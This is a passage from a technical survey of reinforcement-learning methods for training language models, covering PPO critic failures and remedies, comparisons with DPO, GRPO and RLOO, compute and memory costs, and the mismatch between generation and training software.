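The remedy, SP³O, applies the critic's loss at only three positions in each answer, after 30, 60 and 90 per cent of its length. Answers of at least 6,144 tokens have a fourth position at 95 per cent. The critic still makes predictions at every position, and the policy update stays the same. The critic's error fell by 36, 11 and 21 per cent at the three main positions. With a 4-billion-parameter model, SP³O averaged 45.6 per cent on seven mathematics benchmarks, compared with 37.6 for ordinary PPO and 39.3 for GRPO. With an 8-billion-parameter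 model, SP³O averaged 50.5 per cent, PPO 48.5 and GRPO 47.9. The gain over PPO on the larger model is small enough that it could be due to the random seed.

Li and colleagues also varied the positions, and the results don't fit their explanation very well. Three random positions scored 36.6, slightly worse than supervising every token, although they also remove most of the penalty on variation. Eight fixed positions worked about as well as three, but 16 lost much of the gain. In an 8,000-token answer, 16 positions are about 500 tokens apart, which seems far for their updates to be redundant. Covering the end of the answer clearly mattered, since 18 per cent of outputs were repetitive without the fourth position and 1 per cent with it. The evidence for the remedy is decent, at least for the smaller model, but the reason it works is still uncertain.

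### When to ignore the critic

If a critic only adds noise, the policy would do better with a simple average as its baseline. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *EVPO*, showed that explained variance can identify when this is the case. Take $\lambda = 1$ and three variances. $\sigma^2_{\text{value}}$ is how much the true values differ between states, $\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}$ is the luck in how an answer continues from a given state, and $\sigma^2_{\text{error}}$ is the variance of the critic's error. Rewards then vary by $\sigma^2_{\text{value}} + \sigma^2_{\text{noise}}$. Subtracting the critic's prediction removes the true value but adds the error, which leaves $\sigma^2_{\text{error}} + \sigma^2_{\text{noise}}$. Explained variance is one minus the ratio of the two:

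$$\text{EV} = 1 - \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{error}}+\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{value}}+\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{value}}-\sigma^2_{\text{error}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{value}}+\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}}.$$

The critic's explained variance is positive exactly when its errors vary less than the values it predicts. If the values have a variance of 0.05 and the noise in the returns has a variance of 0.20, a constant baseline gives advantages with a variance of 0.25. A critic with an error variance of 0.02 reduces this to 0.22, for an explained variance of 0.12. A critic with an error variance of 0.10 raises it to 0.30, for an explained variance of −0.2. Even a perfect critic would only reach 0.20 here because of the noise, so a low positive figure is not a sign that the critic is failing.

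In a PPO run on Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes, the critic's explained variance stayed low for about 150 steps, while gradients were large and the policy's success rate was erratic. Replacing the critic with a plain average for the first 50 steps made learning faster and steadier, as did training the critic alone for 200 steps beforehand. In another test, adding random noise to a well-trained critic reduced performance, and more noise reduced it further. Performance collapsed at a noise level about twenty times the typical value, so the test shows that a very bad critic is harmful but gives little information about how much error a critic can have before it does harm.

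The EVPO method calculates explained variance for each prompt's group of answers. If the explained variance is positive, EVPO uses the critic. Otherwise, it uses the group's average reward. The table shows the best success rates in per cent. The results for the first three tasks are from 3-billion-parameter models, and those for mathematics are from a 7-billion-parameter model.

| Method | Sokoban | FrozenLake | Online shopping | Mathematics |
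|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 31.4 | 61.1 | 25.2 | 37.3 |
| GRPO | 15.6 | 23.4 | 14.3 | 37.9 |
| EVPO | 60.4 | 68.4 | 30.3 | 41.6 |

Switching at −0.2, −0.1, 0.1 or 0.2 gave worse results than switching at zero. Pan and colleagues prove that the rule never has more variance than the better of the two baselines, but the proof assumes the true explained variance is known, and a small group of answers gives only a rough estimate of it. EVPO also saves no memory, because the critic has to keep training even when the policy update doesn't use it.

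Explained variance also does not measure constant error. A critic that is 0.3 too high everywhere has the same explained variance as a perfect one, because a constant error has no variance.

### Overrating answers that will fail

*Start Classifying* (2026) reports that the critic's predictions were too high, especially for half-finished answers that would probably fail. On AIME problems, the average advantage was −0.60 for wrong answers and 0.23 for right ones, so wrong answers were penalized 2.6 times as strongly as right ones were reinforced.

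The usual critic outputs one number and minimises the squared error. The proposed remedy is a critic that outputs probabilities for 101 possible values and is trained as a classifier, with each target spread over a few neighbouring values. PPO uses only the probability-weighted average of the values, and the policy is trained as before. With this critic, the advantages became almost symmetrical, at about 0.46 in either direction, and a standard measure of prediction error fell by 19 per cent. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the average score on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 15.9 to 18.7 per cent. A simpler classifier with only two outcomes, right and wrong, scored 15.5 per cent, so classification alone doesn't explain the gain.

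The symmetry probably doesn't explain the improvement either. Normalising the advantages subtracts their mean, so it can remove the imbalance, although the paper argues that it would not. In a batch with equal numbers of tokens from right and wrong answers, −0.60 and 0.23 become −0.41 and 0.41 before rescaling. Normalisation can't correct errors that differ from one state to another. These errors also shrank, especially for answers with less than an even chance of success, and they are the more likely source of the improvement.

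### Why dropping cut-off answers multiplies them

Some critics fail because of their training data. An answer that reaches the length limit gets a low reward even if its reasoning was sound, so many developers leave such answers out of training. Zhou, Mang and colleagues (2026) found in *EasyPPO* that leaving them out of PPO training can make almost every answer reach the limit.

The reason is easiest to see for a single prompt, treating a whole answer $y$ as one choice with probability $\pi_\theta(y)$. Let $C$ be the set of answers that finish in time. The probability of finishing is $P(C) = \sum_{y \in C}\pi_\theta(y)$, and the average reward among finished answers is

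$$J_C = \frac{\sum_{y\in C}\pi_\theta(y)\,R(y)}{P(C)}.$$

To see how a change in the policy affects $J_C$, differentiate it with the quotient rule:

$$\nabla J_C = \frac{\sum_{y\in C}\nabla\pi_\theta(y)\,R(y)}{P(C)} - J_C\,\frac{\sum_{y\in C}\nabla\pi_\theta(y)}{P(C)} = \sum_{y\in C}\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{P(C)}\,\big(R(y)-J_C\big)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y).$$

The second step uses $\nabla\pi_\theta = \pi_\theta\nabla\log\pi_\theta$. The result is an average over finished answers of $\nabla\log\pi_\theta$, weighted by the reward minus $J_C$. PPO makes exactly this update before any clipping if the software leaves cut-off answers out of the policy update and the critic predicts $J_C$. A critic trained only on finished answers learns to predict $J_C$. The policy therefore maximises its reward given that it finishes, and nothing encourages it to finish.

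Suppose the policy can choose between a short solution that always finishes and scores 0.4, and an ambitious one that finishes only one time in five, scoring 0.9 when it does and 0 otherwise. The short solution has the higher average score, 0.4 against 0.18. But among finished answers the ambitious one scores higher, 0.9 against 0.4, so the policy moves towards it until four out of five answers hit the limit.

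EasyPPO leaves cut-off answers out of the policy update but keeps them for the critic. If the policy chooses each solution half of the time, finished answers average 0.48 and all answers average 0.29. Lowering the baseline from 0.48 to 0.29 changes the short solution's advantage from negative to positive. In this example, the pull towards the ambitious solution becomes 93 per cent weaker but doesn't quite reverse, because the policy still never learns from the cut-off answers. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this remaining bias and note that the derivation holds for whole answers but may not hold exactly when each token has its own advantage.

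Experiments tested the prediction with a 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model on programming problems with graded scores. Each step used 512 answers of up to 32,768 tokens. When the data was filtered for both the policy and the critic, the reward among finished answers rose, but the share of cut-off answers approached 100 per cent. The same pattern appeared in mathematics. Without any filter, the reward collapsed repeatedly. Filtering for the policy alone worked best, but the reward still dropped suddenly around step 160.

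### Noisy prompts

The remaining instability led Zhou and colleagues to the critic's gradients. For the last layer of the critic, which multiplies a vector $h$ by trained weights, the expected squared size of the gradient at a state $s$ is

$$\|h\|^2\Big[\big(V(s)-\mathbb{E}[R\mid s]\big)^2 + \text{Var}(R\mid s)\Big].$$

The first term in the brackets is the critic's real error, and the second is random variation in the scores. As the critic improves, only the first shrinks. Suppose the scores have a standard deviation of 0.05 for one prompt and 0.3 for another. Once the critic predicts both averages correctly, the squared gradient is 36 times as large for the noisier prompt, although the critic has nothing left to learn from either. This noise would cancel out over unlimited data, but in one batch a few noisy prompts can determine the critic's update. Measurements at three points in training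 agreed with the formula. Prompts with more variable scores had larger gradients, and the pattern became stronger later in training.

EasyPPO divides each prompt's critic loss by the standard deviation of its scores, with a lower limit on the deviation so that prompts with identical scores don't get enormous weights. It also splits each batch into four parts for the critic's updates. Gradient clipping shrinks a whole update when one answer has an extreme gradient, so splitting limits the effect to a quarter of the answers, but it also makes each update noisier. Training with the new weights was stable whether or not the batch was split, but splitting without them turned a temporary drop in reward into a lasting collapse.

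The main comparison covers the programming task, the 2024 AIME, and questions the model answers using a search engine. Each figure is the best score a method reached in a single run.

| Method | Programming | AIME | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.90 | 64.06 | 39.48 |
| PPO, filter for the policy only | 13.91 | 60.73 | 41.74 |
| PPO with a classifying critic | 10.43 | 63.13 | 42.33 |
| VAPO without its imitation loss | 5.58 | 54.90 | 40.36 |
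| EasyPPO | 14.82 | 65.52 | 43.22 |

EasyPPO's gains over PPO are 1.92, 1.46 and 3.74 points. With one run per method, the AIME gain in particular is too small to be sure of. EasyPPO's stability is more interesting, since every other method collapsed on at least one task. The researchers ran the programming task three times with different starting weights for the critic. EasyPPO never collapsed, while PPO with the policy-only filter collapsed in two of the three runs. This is encouraging, but if the two methods were equally likely to collapse, there would still be a one in five chance that both collapses happened to PPO with the filter.

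The table also gives reason to doubt the other remedies. VAPO did far worse than plain PPO on two tasks. The classifying critic also did worse than PPO on two, although it had beaten PPO in its developers' own experiments. Less careful tuning of the rival methods may explain some of this. Explained variance could also be misleading. On the programming task, the classifying critic's explained variance approached 1 only after its policy had collapsed, perhaps because the results of a policy that always fails are easy to predict.

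### Plain PPO without a collapse

In *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used what they call vanilla PPO, with no KL penalty or entropy bonus, to train models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on mathematics and reasoning problems. They report stable training at both sizes. The larger model beat DeepSeek's GRPO-trained model from the same base on three benchmarks after a tenth as many steps, though steps can differ greatly in size.

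This contradicts the idea that PPO can't handle long reasoning, but it fits the diagnoses above well. The critic started from the base model with a new output layer, so it had not already learned to score unfinished answers low. Both networks used $\lambda = 1$, which Hu and colleagues identify as critical, so the reward signal did not shrink with distance from the end of the answer. Each step used 64 answers to each of 128 prompts, or 8,192 in all, which averages out much of the noise that $\lambda = 1$ adds. The critic made 12 updates per step at five times the policy's learning rate, so it could keep up with changes in the policy. The policy made only one update per step, so clipping never took effect.

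Yuan and colleagues' score fell by 12 points when they raised the policy's $\lambda$ from 0.99 to 1, but Hu and colleagues used 1 throughout without trouble. A plausible reason is that Hu and colleagues used many more answers per update, though nobody has varied the batch size and $\lambda$ together to test this.

A later paper, *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (Qi, Zhou and Lee, 2026), concludes that the critic is not an inherent weakness. Its method combines DPPO's limit on policy changes with a critic that can't predict values outside the possible range of rewards, learns from the actual final reward and has access to a reference solution during training. Using a single answer per prompt, the method matched or beat group-based methods in models with 1.5 and 30 billion parameters. However, the comparison counts answers and leaves out the computation and memory that the critic needs.

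### Do the diagnoses apply to learned rewards?

None of these experiments optimised a reward model trained on human preferences. The closest used graded programming scores (EasyPPO) and rewards based on a written list of criteria (Qi and colleagues). How much the findings apply to RLHF has to be judged separately for each cause of critic failure.

The fading follows from arithmetic alone, so it affects any reward that arrives at the end, and it matters more in longer answers. At $\lambda = 0.95$, the first token of a 50-token summary still gets 8 per cent of the reward directly, but the first token of a 500-token chat answer gets practically none. Starting the critic from the reward model should also do less damage when answers are short. That would explain why Zheng and colleagues found the critic's starting point unimportant in RLHF, and why Huang and colleagues could start it from the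 reward model without trouble. In ordinary RLHF the critic also has to predict that same model's scores, so it at least starts out giving finished answers roughly the right scores.

Noisy prompts could be a bigger problem with learned rewards than with checked ones. A right-or-wrong reward has a limited spread, but a reward model's scores have no fixed range and may vary much more for some prompts than for others. EasyPPO's advantage in stability was clearest on the programming task, where scores also vary continuously. The lack of a fixed range is an obstacle for the recipe by Qi and colleagues, which requires the range in advance. Pan and colleagues warn that explained variance may behave differently with a learned reward. The KL penalty also gives the critic a small extra reward to predict at every token.

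The problem with cut-off answers comes from filtering them out, not from the kind of reward. Huang and colleagues avoided it in their summarisation runs by giving cut-off answers a fixed low score and keeping them in both the policy and critic updates.

In the collapse that Zheng and colleagues studied, the policy earned inflated scores from the reward model. Even a perfect critic wouldn't prevent this, because predicting those scores accurately will help the policy reach them sooner.

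## Comparisons of PPO with methods that drop a model

A critic needs memory, preparation and careful tuning, so many developers have replaced PPO with methods that don't use one. Some of these methods also drop the reward model or don't generate answers during training. The table lists the models each method keeps and the memory they need at 7 billion parameters each, calculated the same way as PPO's total of 40 bytes per parameter.

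| Method | Trained models | Frozen models | Model memory | New answers per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | policy, critic | reward model, reference model | 280 GB | usually one |
| ReMax | policy | reward model, reference model | 154 GB | two |
| RLOO | policy | reward model, reference model | 154 GB | two or more |
| GRPO with a reward model | policy | reward model, reference model | 154 GB | often 8 to 64 |
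| GRPO with a checker and no KL penalty | policy | none | 126 GB | often 8 to 64 |
| DPO | policy | reference model | 140 GB | none |

Dropping only the critic removes 45 per cent of the model memory. Verma similarly estimates in *What Broke & Why* that GRPO frees close to half of a run's memory.

### DPO

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) starts from the usual goal of RLHF, which is to maximise the reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the reference model. The best possible policy for this goal has an exact formula:

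$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\big(R(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

It multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by a factor that grows with the reward. $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1, and nobody can compute it in practice because it is a sum over every possible answer. Solving for the reward gives

$$R(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

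A reward model learns only from the difference between two answers to the same prompt, and $Z(x)$ cancels in that difference. DPO therefore puts the policy's own probabilities into the reward model's training loss. With $y_+$ as the preferred answer and $y_-$ as the rejected one, it minimises

$$L^{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_+ \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_- \mid x)}\right),$$

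where $\sigma$ converts log-odds into a probability. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and training has made the preferred answer 148 times as likely as it was under the reference model, and the rejected one 148 times less likely. The logarithms are 5 and −5, so the difference is $0.1 \times 10 = 1$, which stands for a 73 per cent chance that a person prefers the first answer.

DPO training resembles SFT on pairs of existing answers. The DPO paper reports that DPO performed as well as PPO or better with almost no hyperparameter tuning.

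DPO's drawback is that its loss depends only on answers in the dataset. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three possible answers. The reference model chooses A and B half the time each and never chooses C, and the data contains only one comparison, in which A beats B. DPO's loss reaches its minimum as soon as B's probability is zero, even if the policy then chooses C 90 per cent of the time. PPO's KL penalty rules out such a policy. Xu and colleagues also prove that any policy PPO can reach with a reward model trained on the same data minimises the DPO loss too, but that some policies that minimise the DPO loss can't be reached by PPO.

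Real language models never give an answer a probability of exactly zero, so the example is extreme. But in a test with eight prompts and eight possible answers, DPO gave an answer missing from the data a probability of 0.23, up from 0.11. The reward model also overrated such answers, but the KL penalty kept PPO away from them.

### ReMax, RLOO and GRPO

These three methods still generate answers and score them, and replace only the critic. They build on REINFORCE, a policy-gradient method from 1992, which changes the weights in the direction

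$$\big(R(x,y) - b\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x).$$

The baseline $b$ doesn't bias the update as long as it doesn't depend on the sampled answer $y$. This is the main reason to think a simple average can replace a trained critic.

In *ReMax*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2023) argue that PPO was built for general reinforcement learning and ignores three properties of RLHF. Generating another answer is fast compared with, say, repeating an experiment on a robot. The chosen token fully determines the next state, since it is just added to the text. And the reward applies to the whole answer. ReMax has the policy write a second, greedy answer, always choosing the most likely token, and uses that answer's reward as the baseline (*Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks*, a 2024 survey).

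REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) samples $k$ answers to each prompt and compares each one with the average of the others:

$$\hat{A}_i = R_i - \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j \neq i} R_j = \frac{k}{k-1}\,\big(R_i - \bar{R}\big),$$

where $\bar{R}$ is the average of all $k$ rewards. The second form shows how close RLOO is to GRPO, which subtracts $\bar{R}$ and then divides by the group's standard deviation. A version called Dr. GRPO leaves out the division. If one answer in four is correct, the correct answer has an advantage of 1 under RLOO, 0.75 under Dr. GRPO and 1.73 under GRPO, and each wrong answer has minus a third of that. The proportions within the group are the same, so the methods differ mainly in how much weight they give to one prompt compared with another.

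### Simpler methods beat PPO

*Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer et al., 2024) argues that the large, noisy updates that PPO's clip and critic limit are rarely a problem in RLHF. Such updates are a danger to a network that starts from random weights, but an SFT model already puts most of its probability on a few tokens. In the paper's Llama model, the most likely token had about 60 per cent of the probability at each step after the first, and the top 16 tokens together had over 90 per cent.

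They then tested individual parts of PPO. Reward rose steadily as they increased GAE's $\lambda$ from 0 to 1, so relying more on the critic's predictions made training worse. Clipping affected less than 5 per cent of the loss on average, and turning it off did no harm.

The main experiments used reward models trained on human preferences. Models of about 7 billion parameters summarised Reddit posts and answered prompts from Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless dialogues (HH). GPT-4 compared their outputs with answers from the datasets. The table gives win rates in per cent.

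| Method | Summaries, Pythia | HH, Pythia | HH, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, four answers per prompt | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |
| RLOO, two answers per prompt | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 |
| REINFORCE with the average of past rewards as baseline | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| Plain policy gradient with a critic | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
| DPO | 66.6 | 39.0 | 61.9 |

The plain policy gradient is PPO with $\lambda = 1$ and without clipping or the probability ratio, and it still has a critic. Replacing that critic with an average of past rewards gained at most three points. The larger gains came from simplifying the update and from sampling several answers per prompt, which requires generating more text.

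PPO's results with Llama look like a failed run. Its answers averaged 16.5 tokens, compared with 61 for RLOO with four answers per prompt and 104 for DPO. The researchers also tried only two learning rates for PPO and three for RLOO, though every method ended up with the same one. The study is good evidence that PPO is easy to get wrong and that a simpler method can do the same job, but weaker evidence about how well PPO works after careful tuning.

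### Tuned PPO beats DPO

Xu and colleagues did that tuning and identified three decisive settings. They started with a common PPO implementation and a batch of 64 answers, then added one change at a time. For dialogue, they trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on human preferences and scored the results with a separate reward model. For programming, they trained the 34-billion-parameter Code Llama on rewards from test cases. The programming columns give the percentage of APPS benchmark problems that the model solved within five attempts.

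| Version | Dialogue score | Introductory problems | Interview problems | Competition problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.532 | 38.6 | 10.1 | 3.9 |
| Basic PPO | 0.706 | 18.0 | 2.4 | 1.1 |
| With advantage normalisation | 0.716 | 38.1 | 11.4 | 4.6 |
| With a larger batch as well | 0.716 | 42.3 | 14.6 | 7.5 |
| With a moving reference model as well | 0.718 | 44.4 | 18.0 | 9.1 |

The moving reference model is a running average of the policy's weights, so it slowly follows the policy, and the KL penalty doesn't hold the policy near its starting point forever. Basic PPO already achieved most of the gain in dialogue, but it made the model much worse than SFT in programming, where a developer who tried only basic PPO would have concluded that PPO doesn't work.

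With all three changes, PPO beat DPO. On the HH dialogues, GPT-4 preferred PPO's answers 42 per cent of the time and DPO's 30 per cent, and the rest were ties. On CodeContests, a harder set of programming problems, the SFT model solved 15.2 per cent and the PPO model 22.4 per cent, while the DPO model wrote meaningless code and solved none. But PPO's advantage over SFT depended on model size. On the introductory APPS problems, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 29.4 with PPO and 30.0 with SFT.

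A test on safety preferences suggests why DPO performed poorly. When both methods started from a model trained only on general instructions, DPO produced safe answers 55 per cent of the time and PPO over 99 per cent. DPO's rate rose to 72 per cent when the starting model was first trained on safe answers from the preference data. An iterative version of DPO trained the policy on new answers that it had generated and a reward model had labelled. After four rounds, 99.9 per cent of answers were safe, but they were still much less helpful than PPO's. DPO evidently learns better from answers that resemble the policy's own, but obtaining them this way requires generating text during training and using a reward model, both of which DPO was meant to avoid.

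Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, found a much smaller difference. They trained a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model with PPO and with DPO on five preference datasets, using up to 60,908 comparisons from each, and tested the results on 11 benchmarks. PPO had the higher average on every dataset, by 0.7 points overall. It scored 2.9 points higher than DPO in programming and 1.3 higher in reasoning, but 2.5 lower in truthfulness. It also scored 2.3 points higher in safety, but that difference came entirely from one dataset, on which DPO had made the model much less safe.

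The choice of data mattered far more. DPO's average ranged from 54.7 to 61.0 across the same five datasets. Replacing a 13-billion-parameter reward model with a 70-billion-parameter one raised PPO's score on school mathematics from 53 to 58 per cent, but its overall average by only 0.6 points. PPO could also score below the SFT model, which averaged 61.3 with Llama 3. With the large reward model, PPO averaged 65.8 on one set of prompts but 58.9 on another that included more mathematics and programming.

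### How both results can hold

The findings of these studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Ahmadian and colleagues compared PPO with other methods that learn from newly generated answers, while the other two teams compared it with DPO, which learns from old ones. Ahmadian and colleagues also found that RLOO beat DPO on all three of their tests. All three studies are therefore consistent with the view that a policy learns more from its own current answers than from old ones, and none shows that the critic accounts for the difference in performance.

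The direct conflict is between two studies that compared PPO and DPO on the HH dialogues, both using a Llama model with 7 billion parameters. DPO did far better in the first study, and PPO did far better in the second. Tuning is the most likely explanation, given the very short answers in the first study and the effect of three settings in the second. The studies also used different reward models, Llama versions and comparison answers.

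Which method works best also depends on the task. A preference dataset can teach a model a better tone or more caution because it contains many examples of both. In a hard programming task, the policy has to find working solutions, and it learns mostly from trying programs and seeing whether they pass. This favours any method that generates answers during training, with or without a critic.

### What a group of answers costs

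GRPO saves the critic's memory but needs several answers where PPO can use one. It also learns nothing from a group whose answers all get the same reward. If the policy solves a problem with probability $p$, the chance of such a group among $G$ answers is

$$p^G + (1-p)^G.$$

With eight answers, this is under 1 per cent for a problem the policy solves half the time, 43 per cent at $p = 0.9$ and 66 per cent at $p = 0.95$. Using sixteen answers lowers the last figure to 44 per cent but doubles the generation needed. As the policy improves on a fixed set of problems, more of the answers it generates are therefore wasted.

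In *JustRL II* (2026), the MiniCPM RL Team measured this waste in a 2-billion-parameter reasoning model. They trained it on about 100,000 mathematics problems, generating a group of eight answers per problem, with up to 128,000 tokens per answer. The software discarded groups whose answers all received the same reward and generated more until it had enough for an update. It discarded between 55 and 70 per cent of groups throughout the run. At 60 per cent, getting 100 useful groups requires generating 250 groups, or 2,000 answers, of which only 800 are used to train the policy. Answers averaged 30,000 to 50,000 tokens, so generating the discarded ones wasted considerable computation.

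Accuracy on the 2025 AIME rose from about 61 to 74 per cent in the first 150 steps, then did not improve over the next 250. Answers grew longer, and the share that hit the length limit rose from about 1 per cent to between 6 and 8 per cent. The recipe came from He and colleagues, whose own models had kept improving with it for thousands of steps.

The team then kept the groups but added a critic to score individual tokens. This version reached 81 per cent by step 334. The team says both runs used the same data and compute. However, the full recipe also includes correcting wrong labels and removing unsuitable problems, and the detailed account of the 74 per cent run refers to the original, uncleaned data. The seven-point gain may therefore come partly from better data. The comparison also rests on a single run of each method.

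### Keeping a critic without training it

Some methods use a critic's predictions without training the critic during reinforcement learning. *Pretrain Value, Not Reward* (2025) trains a value model beforehand on existing data, then freezes it and uses it in place of both the critic and the reward model. In the paper's tests, this method used 27.5 GB of memory per GPU, compared with 41.4 GB for PPO, and took half as long per batch. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) describes a reward model that also gives sensible scores to unfinished answers, so it can act as the critic without further training. This reduced peak memory by 27 per cent and step time by 19 per cent, with similar final reward scores. Both methods learn from human preferences.

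With verifiable rewards, Li and colleagues froze a critic they had already trained and also used its predictions as the reward. This cut the time per step from 582 to 421 seconds. A 300-step run took 281 GPU-hours, against 388 for ordinary PPO, but training the critic had taken 901. At 107 GPU-hours saved per run, it takes nine runs to make up for training the critic, unless the developers need that first stage anyway to train the policy.

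A frozen critic can also become outdated. It learned from an earlier policy's answers, so its predictions may become less accurate as the policy changes. If the critic supplies the reward too, the policy can learn to exploit the critic's mistakes, just as it can with a reward model.

### One answer per prompt against sixteen

The case for a trained critic has become stronger in 2026. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) reports that models trained with a critic learned more from the same number of answers than models trained without one. The average reward of eight answers poorly predicted the expected reward at individual points within an answer.

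*Best Practice Critic Optimization* gives the most detailed recipe. Its tests began with the same 1,460 solvable mathematics problems as the DPPO experiments. PPO collapsed on them, even with $\lambda = 1$. Replacing its clip with DPPO's limit on changes in probability fixed that, but training became unstable again at $\lambda = 0.99$, where the critic's errors affect the policy more. One cause was that the critic predicted values below 0 and above 1, although every reward was 0 or 1. The remedy passes the critic's raw output $z$ through

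$$V = R_{\min} + (R_{\max} - R_{\min})\left(\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{\pi}\arctan z\right),$$

which always lies between the lowest and highest possible reward.

The recipe also leaves out advantage normalisation, which fixed PPO's poor performance in the experiments by Xu and colleagues. The two results probably apply to different stages of training. When a policy solves nearly every problem, the advantages should shrink towards zero, and the updates should shrink with them. If the advantages' standard deviation has fallen to 0.05, normalisation makes both the advantages and their errors 20 times as large. Xu and colleagues' model still failed most of its programming problems, so its advantages were far from zero. On a larger set of 40,300 problems, leaving out normalisation brought only a modest gain.

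The main comparison was between the new critic-based method and Dr. GRPO, with the same number of answers per step. Dr. GRPO sampled 16 answers to each prompt, while the critic-based method sampled one answer to each of 16 times as many prompts. The critic-based method did better with the 1.5-billion-parameter model and with one of two 30-billion-parameter models, and about equally well with the other. When a language model graded answers against written criteria to provide the rewards, the critic-based method learned faster, but Dr. GRPO eventually caught up. Some of the advantage may come from training on more prompts, which a critic makes possible, rather than from better judgement of individual tokens.

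A badly designed critic could still hurt training. One critic in the experiments used separate lambdas and a length-adjusted $\lambda$, two of the changes behind VAPO's strong result, but it stopped improving after 100 steps on one of the 30-billion-parameter models.

### Batch size can reverse the ranking

*To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest comparison so far, with more than 1,200 training runs, including 96 on language models. It used the same policy objective for PPO and GRPO and varied the number of answers per update. All the language-model rewards were verifiable.

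On mathematics with a 3-billion-parameter model, the best version of PPO led GRPO by 1.9 to 2.7 points with 4 or 16 answers per update, but GRPO matched or beat it with 1,024 or more. On command-line tasks of up to 64 turns with a 4-billion-parameter model, PPO led by up to 5.9 points with 128 or 512 answers per update, and the methods were within 0.6 points of each other with 2,048.

Wei and colleagues explain this with two properties of an update. The first, $c$, measures how closely its average direction matches the true policy gradient, with 1 as a perfect match. The other, $\nu$, is the amount of noise relative to the size of the average update. With $B$ answers per update, the expected match is roughly

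$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1 + \nu/B}}.$$

A larger batch reduces the noise but can't correct a biased direction. Suppose PPO's critic is slightly wrong but steadies the updates, giving $c = 0.8$ and $\nu = 100$, while GRPO has $c = 1$ and $\nu = 1{,}000$. With 100 answers, PPO's match is 0.57 and GRPO's is 0.30. With 10,000 answers, PPO's is 0.80 and GRPO's is 0.95. The two methods have the same match at 1,500 answers.

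Measurements on simulated robots agreed closely with the formula. In one task, GRPO's noise rose from 144 to 4,032 when episodes grew from 5 to 200 actions, which would explain why GRPO needs larger batches for longer tasks. PPO stayed competitive in large batches if it relied little on the critic's later predictions. Wei and colleagues did not measure these gradients in language models, where clipped or masked updates and the Adam optimiser make the link less direct.

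The comparison also measured compute. On the command-line tasks, PPO with 128 answers per update matched GRPO with 512 and used 91 GPU-hours instead of 342. With 2,048 answers, GRPO matched PPO with 18 to 29 per cent less compute. These figures may make ordinary PPO look better than it is, because the critics had prior training and had access to reference solutions or the hidden tests. Each command-line setting also had only one training run.

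### Tuning effort and current practice

Most of these studies tested a method that their researchers had developed or set out to defend, and that method usually won. Ivison and colleagues and Wei and colleagues had no new algorithm to promote, and they found small differences or a ranking that depended on the batch size. This pattern can arise without deliberate bias, because developers try many settings for their own method and often run the alternative with its defaults. If scores vary randomly between runs, the best of ten will be about 1.5 standard deviations above a typical single run, even if none of the settings matters. With a standard deviation of one point, that is twice the average gap that Ivison and colleagues found between PPO and DPO.

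Researchers also have to choose what to hold equal when they compare methods. Using the same number of training steps favours methods that generate more answers per step, while using the same number of answers favours methods with a critic, because the critic's memory and computation aren't counted. Comparing by GPU-hours is fairer, but the results depend on the software. None of the comparisons here measures how often each method would fail over many repeated runs.

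The choice of method currently depends largely on where the reward comes from. For learned reward models, *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* still calls PPO the most common algorithm, although DeepSeek has also used GRPO with them. For mathematics with checkable answers, GRPO is the usual choice. Verma's book uses it for nearly every run, and Wei and colleagues note that open-source developers largely abandoned critics after DeepSeek-R1. For a fixed set of preferences, DPO still needs the least compute. Practice is least settled for long tasks with outside tools, where each attempt takes a lot of compute. Z.ai trained GLM-5 on such tasks without a critic, while Yang and colleagues used PPO with a full-size critic for their 122-billion-parameter model.

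## Measurements of mismatch between generating and training software

Most large systems load the policy into two programs. A generator built for speed, such as vLLM, produces the answers, and a separate trainer calculates the gradients. Even with identical weights, the two programs give slightly different probabilities to the same token. PPO therefore trains on text from a slightly different policy, even if it makes only one update per batch and no answer is stale. This training-inference mismatch comes from the software, so it also affects GRPO and plain policy gradients.

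### How identical weights give different probabilities

Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. Between 256 and 512, bfloat16 can represent only even numbers. Adding 1 to 256 gives 257, which rounds back to 256, and adding another 1 gives 256 again. Adding the two 1s first and then 256 gives 258. GPUs usually keep running sums in 32 bits, which makes these rounding errors much smaller, but a language model does billions of additions for every token.

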